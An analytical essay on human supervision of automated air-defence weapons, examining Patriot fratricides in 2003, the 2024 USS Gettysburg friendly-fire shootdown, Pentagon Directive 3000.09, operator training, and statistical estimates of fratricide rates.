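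Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when tests of Patriot upgrades went off script. Some errors are to be expected, because a test should include cases hard enough to make crews fail. But they also mean that success in scripted events probably overstates how well a crew would do in combat. Without published error rates, nobody outside the Army can tell whether such errors had become rarer by 2017.

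### Why a late test changes little

Hawley describes American weapons development as an "irreversible waterfall". Officials write detailed requirements, a contractor builds to them, engineers test the parts, and only then do soldiers try the whole system, shortly before a formal decision on whether to proceed. By then the design is nearly complete and the programme office judges itself mainly on schedule and spending. If soldiers cannot supervise the system properly, there is rarely money or time to redesign it, so officials are tempted to call the problem a training issue.

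The other choice is to cancel the system. The Federal Aviation Administration did this in the 1990s with an automated air traffic control system, after controllers resisted it and tests raised doubts about its reliability. By Hawley's account, the agency had already spent more than $3.5 billion.

Testing earlier is hard because, as Hawley concedes, specialists in human performance give better advice once a prototype exists. Finding out whether people can supervise a system takes trial and error with skilled operators. Developers would need to build rough versions of the consoles and software early, and revise the requirements based on where soldiers fail.

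The waterfall process explains less about Patriot's software than about its basic design, because the Army has upgraded the software repeatedly. A test that came too late to change Build 6 was early enough to shape Build 7 and its courses. Training is even easier to change because it needs no new hardware. The same shortfall appeared in successive tests, which suggests weak follow-up more than bad timing.

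### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023), requires both testing and training. It applies to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must verify the hardware and software, test the system realistically, and establish training, doctrine and procedures. Together these measures should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended.

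The directive requires consoles to be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires the services to review their training so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. These requirements address the two weaknesses most evident in 2003, which were confusion about modes and ignorance of how the software classified tracks.

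But the directive sets no minimum hours of practice, no acceptable rate of mistaken engagements and no method for proving that a crew can catch errors. Its effect therefore depends largely on who decides what is "appropriate" or "sufficient". The policy dates from 2012, so it did not govern the Build 6 test, but a service could describe that test as meeting most of the directive's wording because there was a training programme, soldiers took part and the consoles let them intervene. An evaluator who read "realistic" and "sufficient confidence" strictly would have disagreed.

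Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Breaking Defense (2023) describes one review before formal development and another before fielding, and says the deputy secretary of defense may waive either one for urgent military need. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through this process.

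Patriot and Aegis would probably not need it anyway, because the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is sensible if supervision works, since these weapons have a narrow, defensive purpose. But it assumes that operators are effective, which Patriot's tests called into doubt. Ordinary testing is the main safeguard for these systems.

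### Revision of the directive and cuts to the test office

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, described the update as pending in July. No reliable public report of its release seems to have appeared by early December.

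The memorandum's main aim is to adopt AI faster, though it also calls for rigorous testing. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new rules shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. No text of the revision has been published, so it is not yet clear whether it would do either.

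The memorandum also orders a curriculum to teach national security staff what AI systems can and cannot do. Such a course could help officials who buy weapons, but a console operator mostly needs practice with the faults of one system.

Congress may write some of these requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, give operators adequate data, and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could help crews more than another general demand for human judgement, because Patriot units failed to warn one another about odd tracks in 2003.

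The draft relies on the Pentagon's test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the office has been shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The services can still run their own tests, but they would be testing weapons they want to acquire. The test office repeatedly reported that Patriot operators were poorly trained, and a smaller staff will find it harder to examine crews as well as equipment.

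*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, the Pentagon would treat a network such as IBCS as a weapon under its rules, even though other equipment fires the missiles. This makes sense for air defence because both shootdowns in 2003 began with a wrong track, not a faulty interceptor.

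### Operator training in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 2023 the group of government experts leading the talks agreed that states should, when necessary, give human operators appropriate training and instructions. The group listed this measure alongside limits on a weapon's targets and on how long and where it operates. It did not say how much training is appropriate or how a state should show that the training works, and its report is not binding.

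The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the standards that allies use. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care and clear human responsibility. Forces with very different weapons can agree on a common aim in these terms, but a crew with eight months' preparation and a crew with 31 months' could both meet them. In September 2025, 42 states told the UN group they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft text. A treaty would give operator training more legal weight, but it would change how crews prepare only if it set a more measurable standard.

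### Has a nominal operator become enough?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that decades of practice with air-defence systems have already lowered the standard of human control that diplomats are trying to set. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 systems from around the world and studied four systems involved in mistaken shootdowns. They argue that as software took over more tasks, operators moved from controlling the weapon to watching it, and that this small role was still too complex to perform well at the speed of an engagement.

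Bode and Watts call the result an emerging norm, meaning a shared and mostly unspoken idea of what is acceptable. If states keep buying and using systems that give the operator little real influence, other states may come to regard this as normal human control, even if no government announces that a person at a console is enough. A treaty that required "meaningful" control could then end up approving existing practice.

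Hawley's experience inside the Army supports this. Air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term. He writes that officials and developers considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the console. He regards a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

The catalogue can show that automation is widespread, but a list of a system's functions does not reveal how much influence its crew has. The four cases are all failures, so they cannot show how often crews prevented a mistake, and not all of them involve a machine that left people with too little to do. The Vincennes had correct data on the airliner, and its crew decided to fire. An Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. Iran's investigators concluded that this happened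 because the crew had not realigned the launcher after moving it and had fired without permission, though Canada found the account incomplete. There is little public evidence of what the crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 saw on its screens. The 2003 Patriot case is the clearest example of the problem that Bode and Watts describe.

The Army's reforms after 2003, such as Weapon Safe and training crews to question the system's labels, went further than a purely nominal standard would require. Bode and Watts acknowledge such tactical changes after failures, but object that they led to no deeper reconsideration of automation. Hawley's account of Build 6 supports their objection in the Army's case, because officials sought to release the new software after crews had shown that they could not supervise it reliably.

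Bode and Watts propose that operators should understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, be able to question the machine's choices, and be able to abort an attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on the first three. Better training could have taught them how the software defined an anti-radiation missile and made them readier to question the label, but they needed a data link to see the wider airspace. Bode and Watts call stringent training necessary but "not a panacea".

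Comparing how the software performs with and without a crew would test their criticism in practice. A crew has real control if it stops most of the mistaken shots the software would have fired, without letting many more missiles through. If it stops hardly any, it is an operator in name only, whatever its rank, certificates or switches. No government seems to have published such a comparison.

### The reply from saturation attacks

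Supporters of automatic mode reply by citing saturation attacks, in which an enemy deliberately launches more than the defence can handle at once. Even Hawley accepts a high level of automation against such attacks.

Suppose 20 missiles need a decision within one minute, and a crew takes ten seconds to check and approve each shot. The crew could handle six. A much better trained crew that needed only five seconds could handle 12, leaving eight missiles unopposed. If the crew approved all 20 at once to save time, it would not really be supervising, because it would not have checked each shot.

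Hypersonic missiles strengthen the point because they could leave almost no time for a decision (Cowen and Williams, 2021, *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*). Cowen and Williams claim that no amount of training can make up for a confusing display. They work for a company that specialises in designing systems around their users, so they have an interest in better displays, but their claim fits what happened near Karbala, where the same order had different effects depending on the mode.

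The reply justifies automatic fire during a saturation attack, but not throughout a war in which such attacks are possible. In 2003, Patriot's crews faced nine missiles over several weeks, too few to saturate them. The command in the Middle East that reported shooting down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months averaged fewer than three a day. Many will have arrived in salvos, so its crews probably needed automatic mode at times, but they must also have spent long periods with friendly aircraft overhead and few targets.

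Restricting automatic mode to salvos is also risky, because the first missiles may arrive before anyone changes the setting, and every change gives a tired crew another chance to forget which mode is on. Commanders who expect a large attack will therefore be tempted to leave the system in automatic mode, especially when missing a missile seems worse than endangering a passing jet.

Software could sort the targets, firing automatically on tracks that several radars have followed from a known launch area and holding the doubtful ones for the crew. In the example above, if two tracks were doubtful, the crew would need 20 seconds to check them while the system dealt with the other 18. Cowen and Williams similarly recommend requiring the operator's consent to each action except when there is almost no time, and having the system warn the operator when it is working outside normal conditions.

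This would give a skilled crew the cases where its judgement is most useful, but it depends on the software identifying which of its classifications are uncertain. It might have flagged the Tornado, because the supposed missile had come from no known launch site. It would have helped less near Karbala, where two batteries reported the same false missile. An operational test could measure how often the software labels such errors as certain, if the testers include false tracks that more than one radar reports and do not warn the crew.

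## USS Gettysburg, 2024

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that whether a crew trusts its machine too much may depend less on the machine than on the service that trains the crew. It compares Patriot with Aegis, which can do much the same things automatically. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the paper in November 2024. An early test of the argument came a month later, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one.

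### The Army's habits and the Navy's

An Aegis crew sets the automation through "doctrines", rules that the crew can switch on separately. One doctrine queries aircraft in a chosen area by IFF, another assigns identities, and a third removes false tracks, such as weather, from the display. With the Auto SM doctrine, the system picks out threatening targets and the crew fires by hand, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. With Auto-Special, the system fires on any target that meets set conditions unless someone stops it.

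Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference between the two forces to guidance, training and staffing. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and drills taught crews to trust the system. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns them that IFF equipment may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the system's decisions and the Navy favoured people's.

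This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The training documents show how the Navy wanted its crews to behave, which may differ from what they did. The shootdowns in the comparison were 15 years apart and involved crews of very different sizes. Kahn and colleagues also accept the doubtful claim that Aegis identified the airliner correctly in 1988.

The 1991 manual also relies on IFF more than its warning suggests. It tells crews to send aircraft towards a contact that does not reply, but to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short. Time is usually short during an attack, so under this rule a broken IFF set can be enough to make a friendly contact a target.

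If Kahn and colleagues are right, Navy crews should err mainly by misreading good data and seldom by trusting bad equipment. Gettysburg's crew seems to have made both mistakes.

### The night of 21 December

The Navy released its heavily redacted, 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw it. Air Force Times gives the fullest account of the timing. Its times appear to be in UTC, three hours behind local time.

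Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. The group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships. Gettysburg arrived on 18 December, after the carrier. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, Gettysburg was the most advanced ship of its class, after a long modernisation that included its air-defence equipment.

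The group launched strikes on Yemen at about 17:00 on 21 December. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, failed at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00. The Houthis hit back sooner than the crews expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, a U.S. official told The War Zone (*F/A-18F Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). Commanders also switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. The switch surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to voice concern.

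The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets then returned while a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information centre. A helicopter was landing on the ship, which meant reducing the main radar's coverage. The ship's IFF was malfunctioning, as was the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft that monitors the airspace for the whole group. People on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. When two F/A-18 Super Hornets appeared on their screens as "unknown", they mistook the jets for cruise missiles.

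Gettysburg fired two missiles between 23:25 and 23:26. The crew of one Super Hornet watched the first missile climb and turn towards them, and ejected before it hit. The second missile chased another Super Hornet, which the first jet had just refuelled, and passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. Nobody was seriously hurt.

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had taken for a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the group's admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire. An immediate order might not have saved the first jet, but it could have prevented the second shot. The delay also left the third jet at risk.

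### What Aegis did and what people decided

The investigation treats both shots as decisions by Gettysburg's captain and calls them "neither reasonable nor prudent". Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Aegis fired by itself.

The ship's combat system was supposed to gather and display the evidence automatically. It tracked the jets and should have matched their IFF replies and Link 16 reports to those tracks, marking them as friendly. Instead the jets stayed "unknown", and it was apparently people who decided they were missiles. In the Tornado's case, by contrast, Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as hostile.

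*Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators found the crew relied too much on the ship's technology. The crew believed that Link 16 and IFF were working, so they expected the screen to label any friendly aircraft as friendly, and they relied on the absence of that label. Training crews to question what the screen shows would not necessarily prevent this, because they also need to ask what it may have left out.

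In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes another automatic step. Before any missile launch, the ship sends a query in Mode 5, an encrypted IFF code, and the system blocks the shot if it receives a valid reply. But this safeguard depends on the same equipment that was failing. If the system didn't block a shot, a crew that counted on it could easily take that as confirmation that the target was hostile.

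Eyer wrote in February 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on unnamed sources. The official findings later confirmed much of his outline, including the faulty IFF and the helicopter landing. The details that only Eyer gives are less certain.

The crew also failed to use good evidence. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigation as finding "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The unused evidence resembles the Vincennes case, and the misplaced faith in the equipment resembles the Patriot case. One shootdown cannot disprove a claim about how two services generally behave, and the Navy may have changed its training since 1991. But a large team and manual identification did not make this crew sceptical before they fired.

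### Practising with friendly aircraft

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of integrated training first among the contributing causes. Gettysburg and Truman were apart for nearly 60% of their time under way. Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

They had also practised little together before deploying. The Navy had planned a ten-day group sail but cut it to two days because it was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. One strike group official told investigators that this left time only to work down a list: "We never got the chance to say 'that does not work'". Crews who work through a list practise procedures, but they may not find out which ones fail when ships and aircraft use them together.

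Joint practice teaches a ship's crew what a returning squadron looks like on their screens. A jet flying back from Yemen and a missile fired from Yemen may approach a carrier from much the same direction, and both may be descending. A jet about to land normally flies much more slowly than a missile, but the crew have to remember to check the speed. Knowing the jets' expected route, height and arrival time also helps. Joint practice also teaches the pilots what they need to tell the ship's crew.

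Gettysburg's crew lacked this information on 21 December partly because the ship had taken no part in planning the strikes. Members of the watch did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the jets would return. The air wing's defence briefing did not reach every unit, and the group's air-defence commander had not fully approved it. A proper briefing could have filled some of these gaps that afternoon, even for a crew with little joint training.

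Longer exercises are also more likely to expose faulty equipment, especially when the fault is intermittent and a short exercise can miss it. In a hypothetical case, a fault hides the identity of one returning jet in 50, and 20 jets return each day. Two days of flying would have a 55% chance of revealing the fault, and ten days would have a 98% chance.

Extra days at sea would have helped only if someone had acted on the faults found. Early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's main system for working with other units, according to Business Insider. The problems affected identification, tracking and the coordination of weapons.

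The Navy has published no comparison with better-prepared ships, so it is hard to know how much difference more joint training would have made. In *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a senior officer told The War Zone that the IFF fault was "across the board" and that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. Business Insider calls the shootdown the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. The fault alone was therefore probably not enough to cause a shootdown, which supports the investigators' emphasis on people.

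Luck also played a part in that record. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, but its missiles missed because of a malfunction. Germany trains its own crews, so American training cannot fully explain such errors.

### Why nobody stopped the shots

"Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up about a suspected mistake firmly enough to get it corrected. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation's finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not use forceful backup, although the Navy had trained and certified them in it.

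Eyer describes three people who came close to stopping the engagement. One operator on Gettysburg received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar's coverage. When the radar picked the jet up again, someone labelled it as an incoming missile, and the operator did not stop the engagement. A second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer system. The third person, on the carrier, said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but was not insistent enough for anyone to act.

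The Navy had spent years after Vincennes studying how to train teams to back each other up. On Gettysburg, sharing information was not enough. If Eyer is right, the operator who pressed the button had passed on the correct fact, but the captain never took it in.

A better exercise would give one junior sailor the only evidence that a target is friendly and record whether the captain hears about it before firing. Captains need this practice as much as operators do, because they have to give others a chance to interrupt and notice when someone does. The exercise would also be more realistic if the people taking part were going to serve together. Investigators linked the poor communication to weak cohesion and the lack of joint training, and sailors who barely know one another's voices may well find it harder to contradict a senior officer.

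The group's admiral and staff could have stopped the captain too. Navy strike groups use "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts without asking permission and a superior steps in to prevent a mistake. This gives the staff much the same job as a Patriot crew in automatic mode, since the ship fires unless they stop it. The investigation found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, but it came about a minute after the first, so stopping it would have required the staff to be following the engagement closely already.

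The investigation found that sailors had certified in forceful backup, but it also largely faulted those in the combat information centre for being poorly trained, according to a news story carried by Fine Day Radio. Both findings can be true if the certification standard was too low. Eyer claims that the Navy has too few cruisers to hold one back, so Gettysburg qualified with a performance that would have failed in the 2000s.

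A senior Navy official told Breaking Defense that commanders do not certify ships unless they are "manned, trained and equipped" for the mission, but acknowledged that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled. The investigation's finding that watchstanders' proficiency was "deficient" fits Eyer's account better than the official's. It does not establish that the standard had fallen over time, which would require comparing old and new scores.

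### What training could have caught

The new watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. A malfunction makes a missing reply weaker evidence that a track is hostile. Suppose ten unidentified tracks approach a carrier, of which eight are returning jets and two are missiles. If IFF fails for 5% of friendly aircraft, a track that does not reply has about a 17% chance of being a jet. If IFF fails for half of them, the chance is 67%. A crew that believes every jet has landed will put the chance at zero in either case.

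Nobody needed new equipment to correct these two beliefs. The outgoing watch could have described the IFF problems, and the new one could have asked the carrier how many aircraft were still in the air. Other problems were harder or impossible to detect from the ship:

| Problem | Could Gettysburg's crew have known? | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| IFF failing intermittently | Yes, several sailors had noticed it | A thorough handover between watches |
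| Jets still returning | Yes, by asking the carrier | Joint planning and practice |
| Jet reappearing after the helicopter landing* | Yes, an operator had already identified it | Practice at rechecking tracks that reappear |
| Shared radar network out of action* | Yes, the crew knew but had not reported it | Reporting the fault to the group |
| Correct identification stuck in the computer* | Only if the operator had also said it aloud | Spoken reports and a software repair |
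| IFF and position messages stuck in Aegis* | Probably not, since the Navy had not told them of the fault | A software repair, and warning crews until then |

*These details come from Eyer.*

The shared radar network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines data from several ships and aircraft. Eyer thinks it would have identified the jet independently of the other systems. Training can teach a crew that missing replies are weak evidence. The stuck messages are the clearest case of a problem that training could not have fixed, because the information never reached the crew's screens.

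Equipment faults clearly contributed to the shootdown. The investigation's list of IFF symptoms, quoted by The War Zone, includes out-of-date replies, missing Mode 5 replies and a failure to match IFF data with the shared radar network. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although its own account includes the IFF malfunction. The crew could have overcome most of the equipment's faults by talking to one another and to the carrier, so better training had a fair chance of preventing the shootdown. It had a better chance here than near Karbala in 2003, where a second battery had reported the same false missile.

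A simple warning about known software faults would have been some of the most useful training. Eyer writes that the Navy's engineers deliver Aegis software with known faults and do not tell the ships about them because they consider the faults minor. One of the faults that mattered that night had been known since 2021. Patriot crews in 2003 also received no warning about the errors that earlier tests had found. A crew would probably forget a long list of software defects, but could remember that friendly jets sometimes show up as unknown.

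### Repairs, retraining and discipline

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, officials told The War Zone. They also reported 15 training initiatives led by the centre that develops tactics for surface ships. It is hard to judge from that number alone whether crews now challenge mistakes more often. The Navy could find out by scoring crews in exercises where IFF fails without warning and friendly jets return during an attack.

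Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, promised in January 2025 to apply the lessons, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Navy has since set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to get lessons from accidents into future training. Hakimzadeh also recommended sending the investigation to dozens of Navy units and commands so that other crews could learn from it. The public version leaves out many conclusions, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the remedies match the causes.

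Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. Eyer and The Washington Times describe the captain's departure as a normal change of command, although Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, which can sound like a dismissal. Officials would not say whom they had disciplined. The measures ranged from making people requalify for their watch positions to procedures under military law, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

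Eyer had predicted that the Navy would blame one captain and not address the wider causes. This was partly wrong, since the investigation also criticised the strike group's staff and the Navy paid for software repairs. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the findings, also accepted personal responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency, and thought that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".

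## Whether training has reduced the shooting down of friendly aircraft

Patriot's record in the 2003 war is the natural baseline for judging later training. American units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, and Hawley puts the fratricide rate at 18%. Public figures from later wars suggest a far lower rate, but they are weak evidence that training caused the fall, because the baseline rests on two events and the wars differed in ways that probably mattered more than the crews did.

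### What two shootdowns in 11 engagements can show

The exact 95% confidence interval for two in 11 engagements is about 2% to 52%. A force that typically fired on friendly aircraft in anywhere from one in 40 to half of its engagements could therefore have had the 2003 result by chance.

If the true fratricide rate was 18% and never changed, the probability of *n* engagements in a row without a fratricide would be (9/11)ⁿ. This falls to about 0.05 when *n* is 15, so 15 such engagements would make chance an unlikely explanation. The true rate is unknown, however, and if it was 2.3%, the bottom of the interval, the same standard would require about 130 engagements.

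A fairer test allows for luck in both periods. If two fratricides were distributed at random among 48 engagements, the 11 of 2003 and 37 later ones, the chance that both would fall in the first 11 is (11 × 10)/(48 × 47), or just under 5%. The Army would therefore need 37 later engagements without a fratricide, not 15, before chance became an unlikely explanation for its better record.

Even this test is biased in favour of the reforms, because the Army started them after a war in which it shot down unusually many friendly aircraft. The number would probably have fallen afterwards even if the reforms had no effect.

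### Counting by shots or by friendly flights

The rate per engagement also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have produced a rate of 2.2%, even though the crews would have been no more careful.

The risk per flight is more useful to a pilot. Based on the Defense Science Board's count of 41,000 coalition flights, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. If the 2003 rate were exactly right, about 61,000 flights without a friendly shootdown would make chance an unlikely explanation for their absence. The number rises to about 142,000 if the test also allows for luck in 2003.

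Flights are an imperfect measure too, because an aircraft's risk depends on how many batteries it passes within range. Official counts of the batteries differ. The Defense Science Board lists up to 40 American and 22 allied fire units, whereas the U.S. Army counted 41 American batteries and 13 from its allies. American batteries fired both fatal shots, and the two American counts nearly agree. Over the board's 30 days of war, there was about one fratricide for every 600 days that an American battery spent deployed.

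### The public figures since 2003

No government seems to publish the number of Patriot engagements alongside the number of friendly flights, so later figures use different units. Reuters (2026) compiled the interceptions, by any system, that Gulf defence ministries reported in the first days of the war with Iran. Fox News reported a CSIS estimate of how many Patriot interceptors American forces fired in 39 days. For Ukraine, *$6m fireworks* (2026) gives a defence ministry figure that the ministry later said covered only certain advanced interceptors.

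| Conflict and system | Public figure | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003, American Patriot | 11 engagements | 2 |
| Ukraine, four years to March 2026, Patriot | 600 interceptors of certain types | 1 suspected |
| Red Sea, 2024, USS Gettysburg | 2 shots at friendly jets | 1 |
| UAE, Qatar and Kuwait, to 3 March 2026, all systems | 448 ballistic missiles intercepted | 3 over Kuwait, but probably not by a ground-based system |
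| War with Iran, 39 days of 2026, American Patriot | 1,060 to 1,430 interceptors | None publicly confirmed |

Crews often fire more than one interceptor at a target, so the number of interceptors fired is not the number of engagements. Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026) reports that Gulf countries used at least 2,400 interceptors while Iran fired almost 1,200 ballistic missiles at them. If they fired none at drones, they used about two per missile. At that ratio, American Patriot crews would have carried out about 530 to 715 engagements. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia reported what they had intercepted, but a count of interceptions leaves out shots that missed.

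Still, the rate per engagement clearly fell. In 2003 Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft for every nine missiles it brought down. The American command reported bringing down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months. At the 2003 ratio, it would also have destroyed about 270 friendly aircraft, but the actual number was far lower. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war with Iran by early October and attributes three to friendly fire.

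Chance cannot explain so large a fall, but the number of enemy weapons can explain most of it. The comparison per flight is much less convincing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that 200 fighters had taken part in the campaign by its fourth day. If each flew once or twice a day for 40 days, past as many Patriot batteries as in 2003, Patriot would have had a 46% to 68% chance of hitting none of them at the old rate per flight. Including tankers and transports would lower that chance, but 40 days without Patriot hitting a friendly aircraft would be weak evidence that crews had improved.

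The count of friendly losses may also be too low. The Congressional Research Service's list, which is based on public statements and news reports, includes at least 45 Reaper drones but does not give a cause for each loss. A German warship had already fired on a Reaper by mistake in 2024, so American or allied forces could have shot down a few of these drones without outsiders learning of it.

The best-known suspected case in Ukraine is an F-16 that crashed in August 2024 during a large Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. A member of parliament, Mariana Bezuhla, said a Ukrainian Patriot had shot it down because units had failed to coordinate. Ukraine investigated, but no published finding seems to have settled the cause. If a Patriot did shoot it down, and 600 interceptors meant 300 engagements, the rate would be about 0.3%, with an interval reaching up to 1.8%.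 That would be far below the 18% of 2003, but Ukrainian crews face many missiles and have few friendly aircraft overhead, so their rate would be low even if they checked no more carefully than the crews of 2003.

The cruiser Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets and destroyed one, so it committed one fratricide if losses are counted and two if engagements are counted. Counting only losses makes a crew's record look better when its missile misses. Calculating a fratricide rate for Aegis would also require the number of targets that American ships engaged and the number of friendly aircraft that flew within their range, and the published accounts of that night give neither.

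### What changed along with the training

In a simple model that helps separate the possible causes, the expected number of fratricides is *N* × *m* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of friendly flights within Patriot's reach, *m* is the chance that the system misclassifies one as a target, and *c* is the chance that the crew or its commanders stop the shot. Training mainly raises *c*.

With 41,000 flights, a mistake on one flight in 10,000 and a 50% chance of catching it, the model predicts about two fratricides, as in 2003. That figure falls to about 0.5 if better equipment cuts the mistakes to one in 40,000 flights, or if training raises the crews' chance of catching a mistake to 87.5% with the same equipment. Counting only destroyed aircraft therefore cannot show whether the equipment or the training was responsible for the fall.

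The Army and the other services changed the equipment as well as the training. The Defense Science Board had asked for more operator control through changes in "software, displays, and training". It had also asked for Mode 4 IFF to be repaired and for safe return corridors for aircraft. Later Patriot software corrected some of the classification faults, and the Army added Weapon Safe. The services replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5, although equipment using Mode 5 can also fail, as it did in the Gettysburg case. Each of these equipment changes could have reduced fratricide even if the training had no effect.

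Restricting firing authority may have had an even quicker effect. After Patriot batteries began needing permission for each shot in 2003, they hit no more friendly aircraft in that war, although the Army had not retrained anyone in the meantime. But this does not prove that the new rule worked, because the batteries did not fire at anything else either. Both shootdowns happened in the first 14 days of a 30-day war. If the risk had been the same throughout, the chance of that would have been about 22%.

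A shortage of missiles may now be having a similar effect. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* puts the American stock of Patriot interceptors at under 1,000 in July 2026 and warns that forces may have to take more risks with interceptions. A commander saving missiles has a reason to hold fire on a doubtful track. That would endanger fewer friendly aircraft and might let more hostile missiles through, but neither result would show how well the crew could tell the two apart.

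Some changes could hide an improvement from training. Iran's and Russia's attack drones fill the screen with slow objects that are harder to tell from aircraft than ballistic missiles are. If the system now makes more mistakes but crews catch a larger share of them, the number of friendly aircraft shot down might not change.

### Flight 752 over Tehran

Rules on who may authorise firing protect aircraft only if crews follow them, which depends partly on training. On 8 January 2020 a crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. This was a mistaken engagement of a civilian airliner, so a count of fratricides would not include it.

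Iran's accident investigators described a chain of errors at a mobile launcher. The crew had moved it without realigning it with north, so the directions on its display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired without the required permission.

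On this account, better routine training might have been enough, since realigning a launcher and waiting for an order are both standard procedures. A crew with more adaptive expertise would have had another chance to catch the mistake, because the misalignment affected the target's apparent direction but not its height or speed. The target was climbing steadily like an airliner, near a busy civil airport where other flights had left safely that morning.

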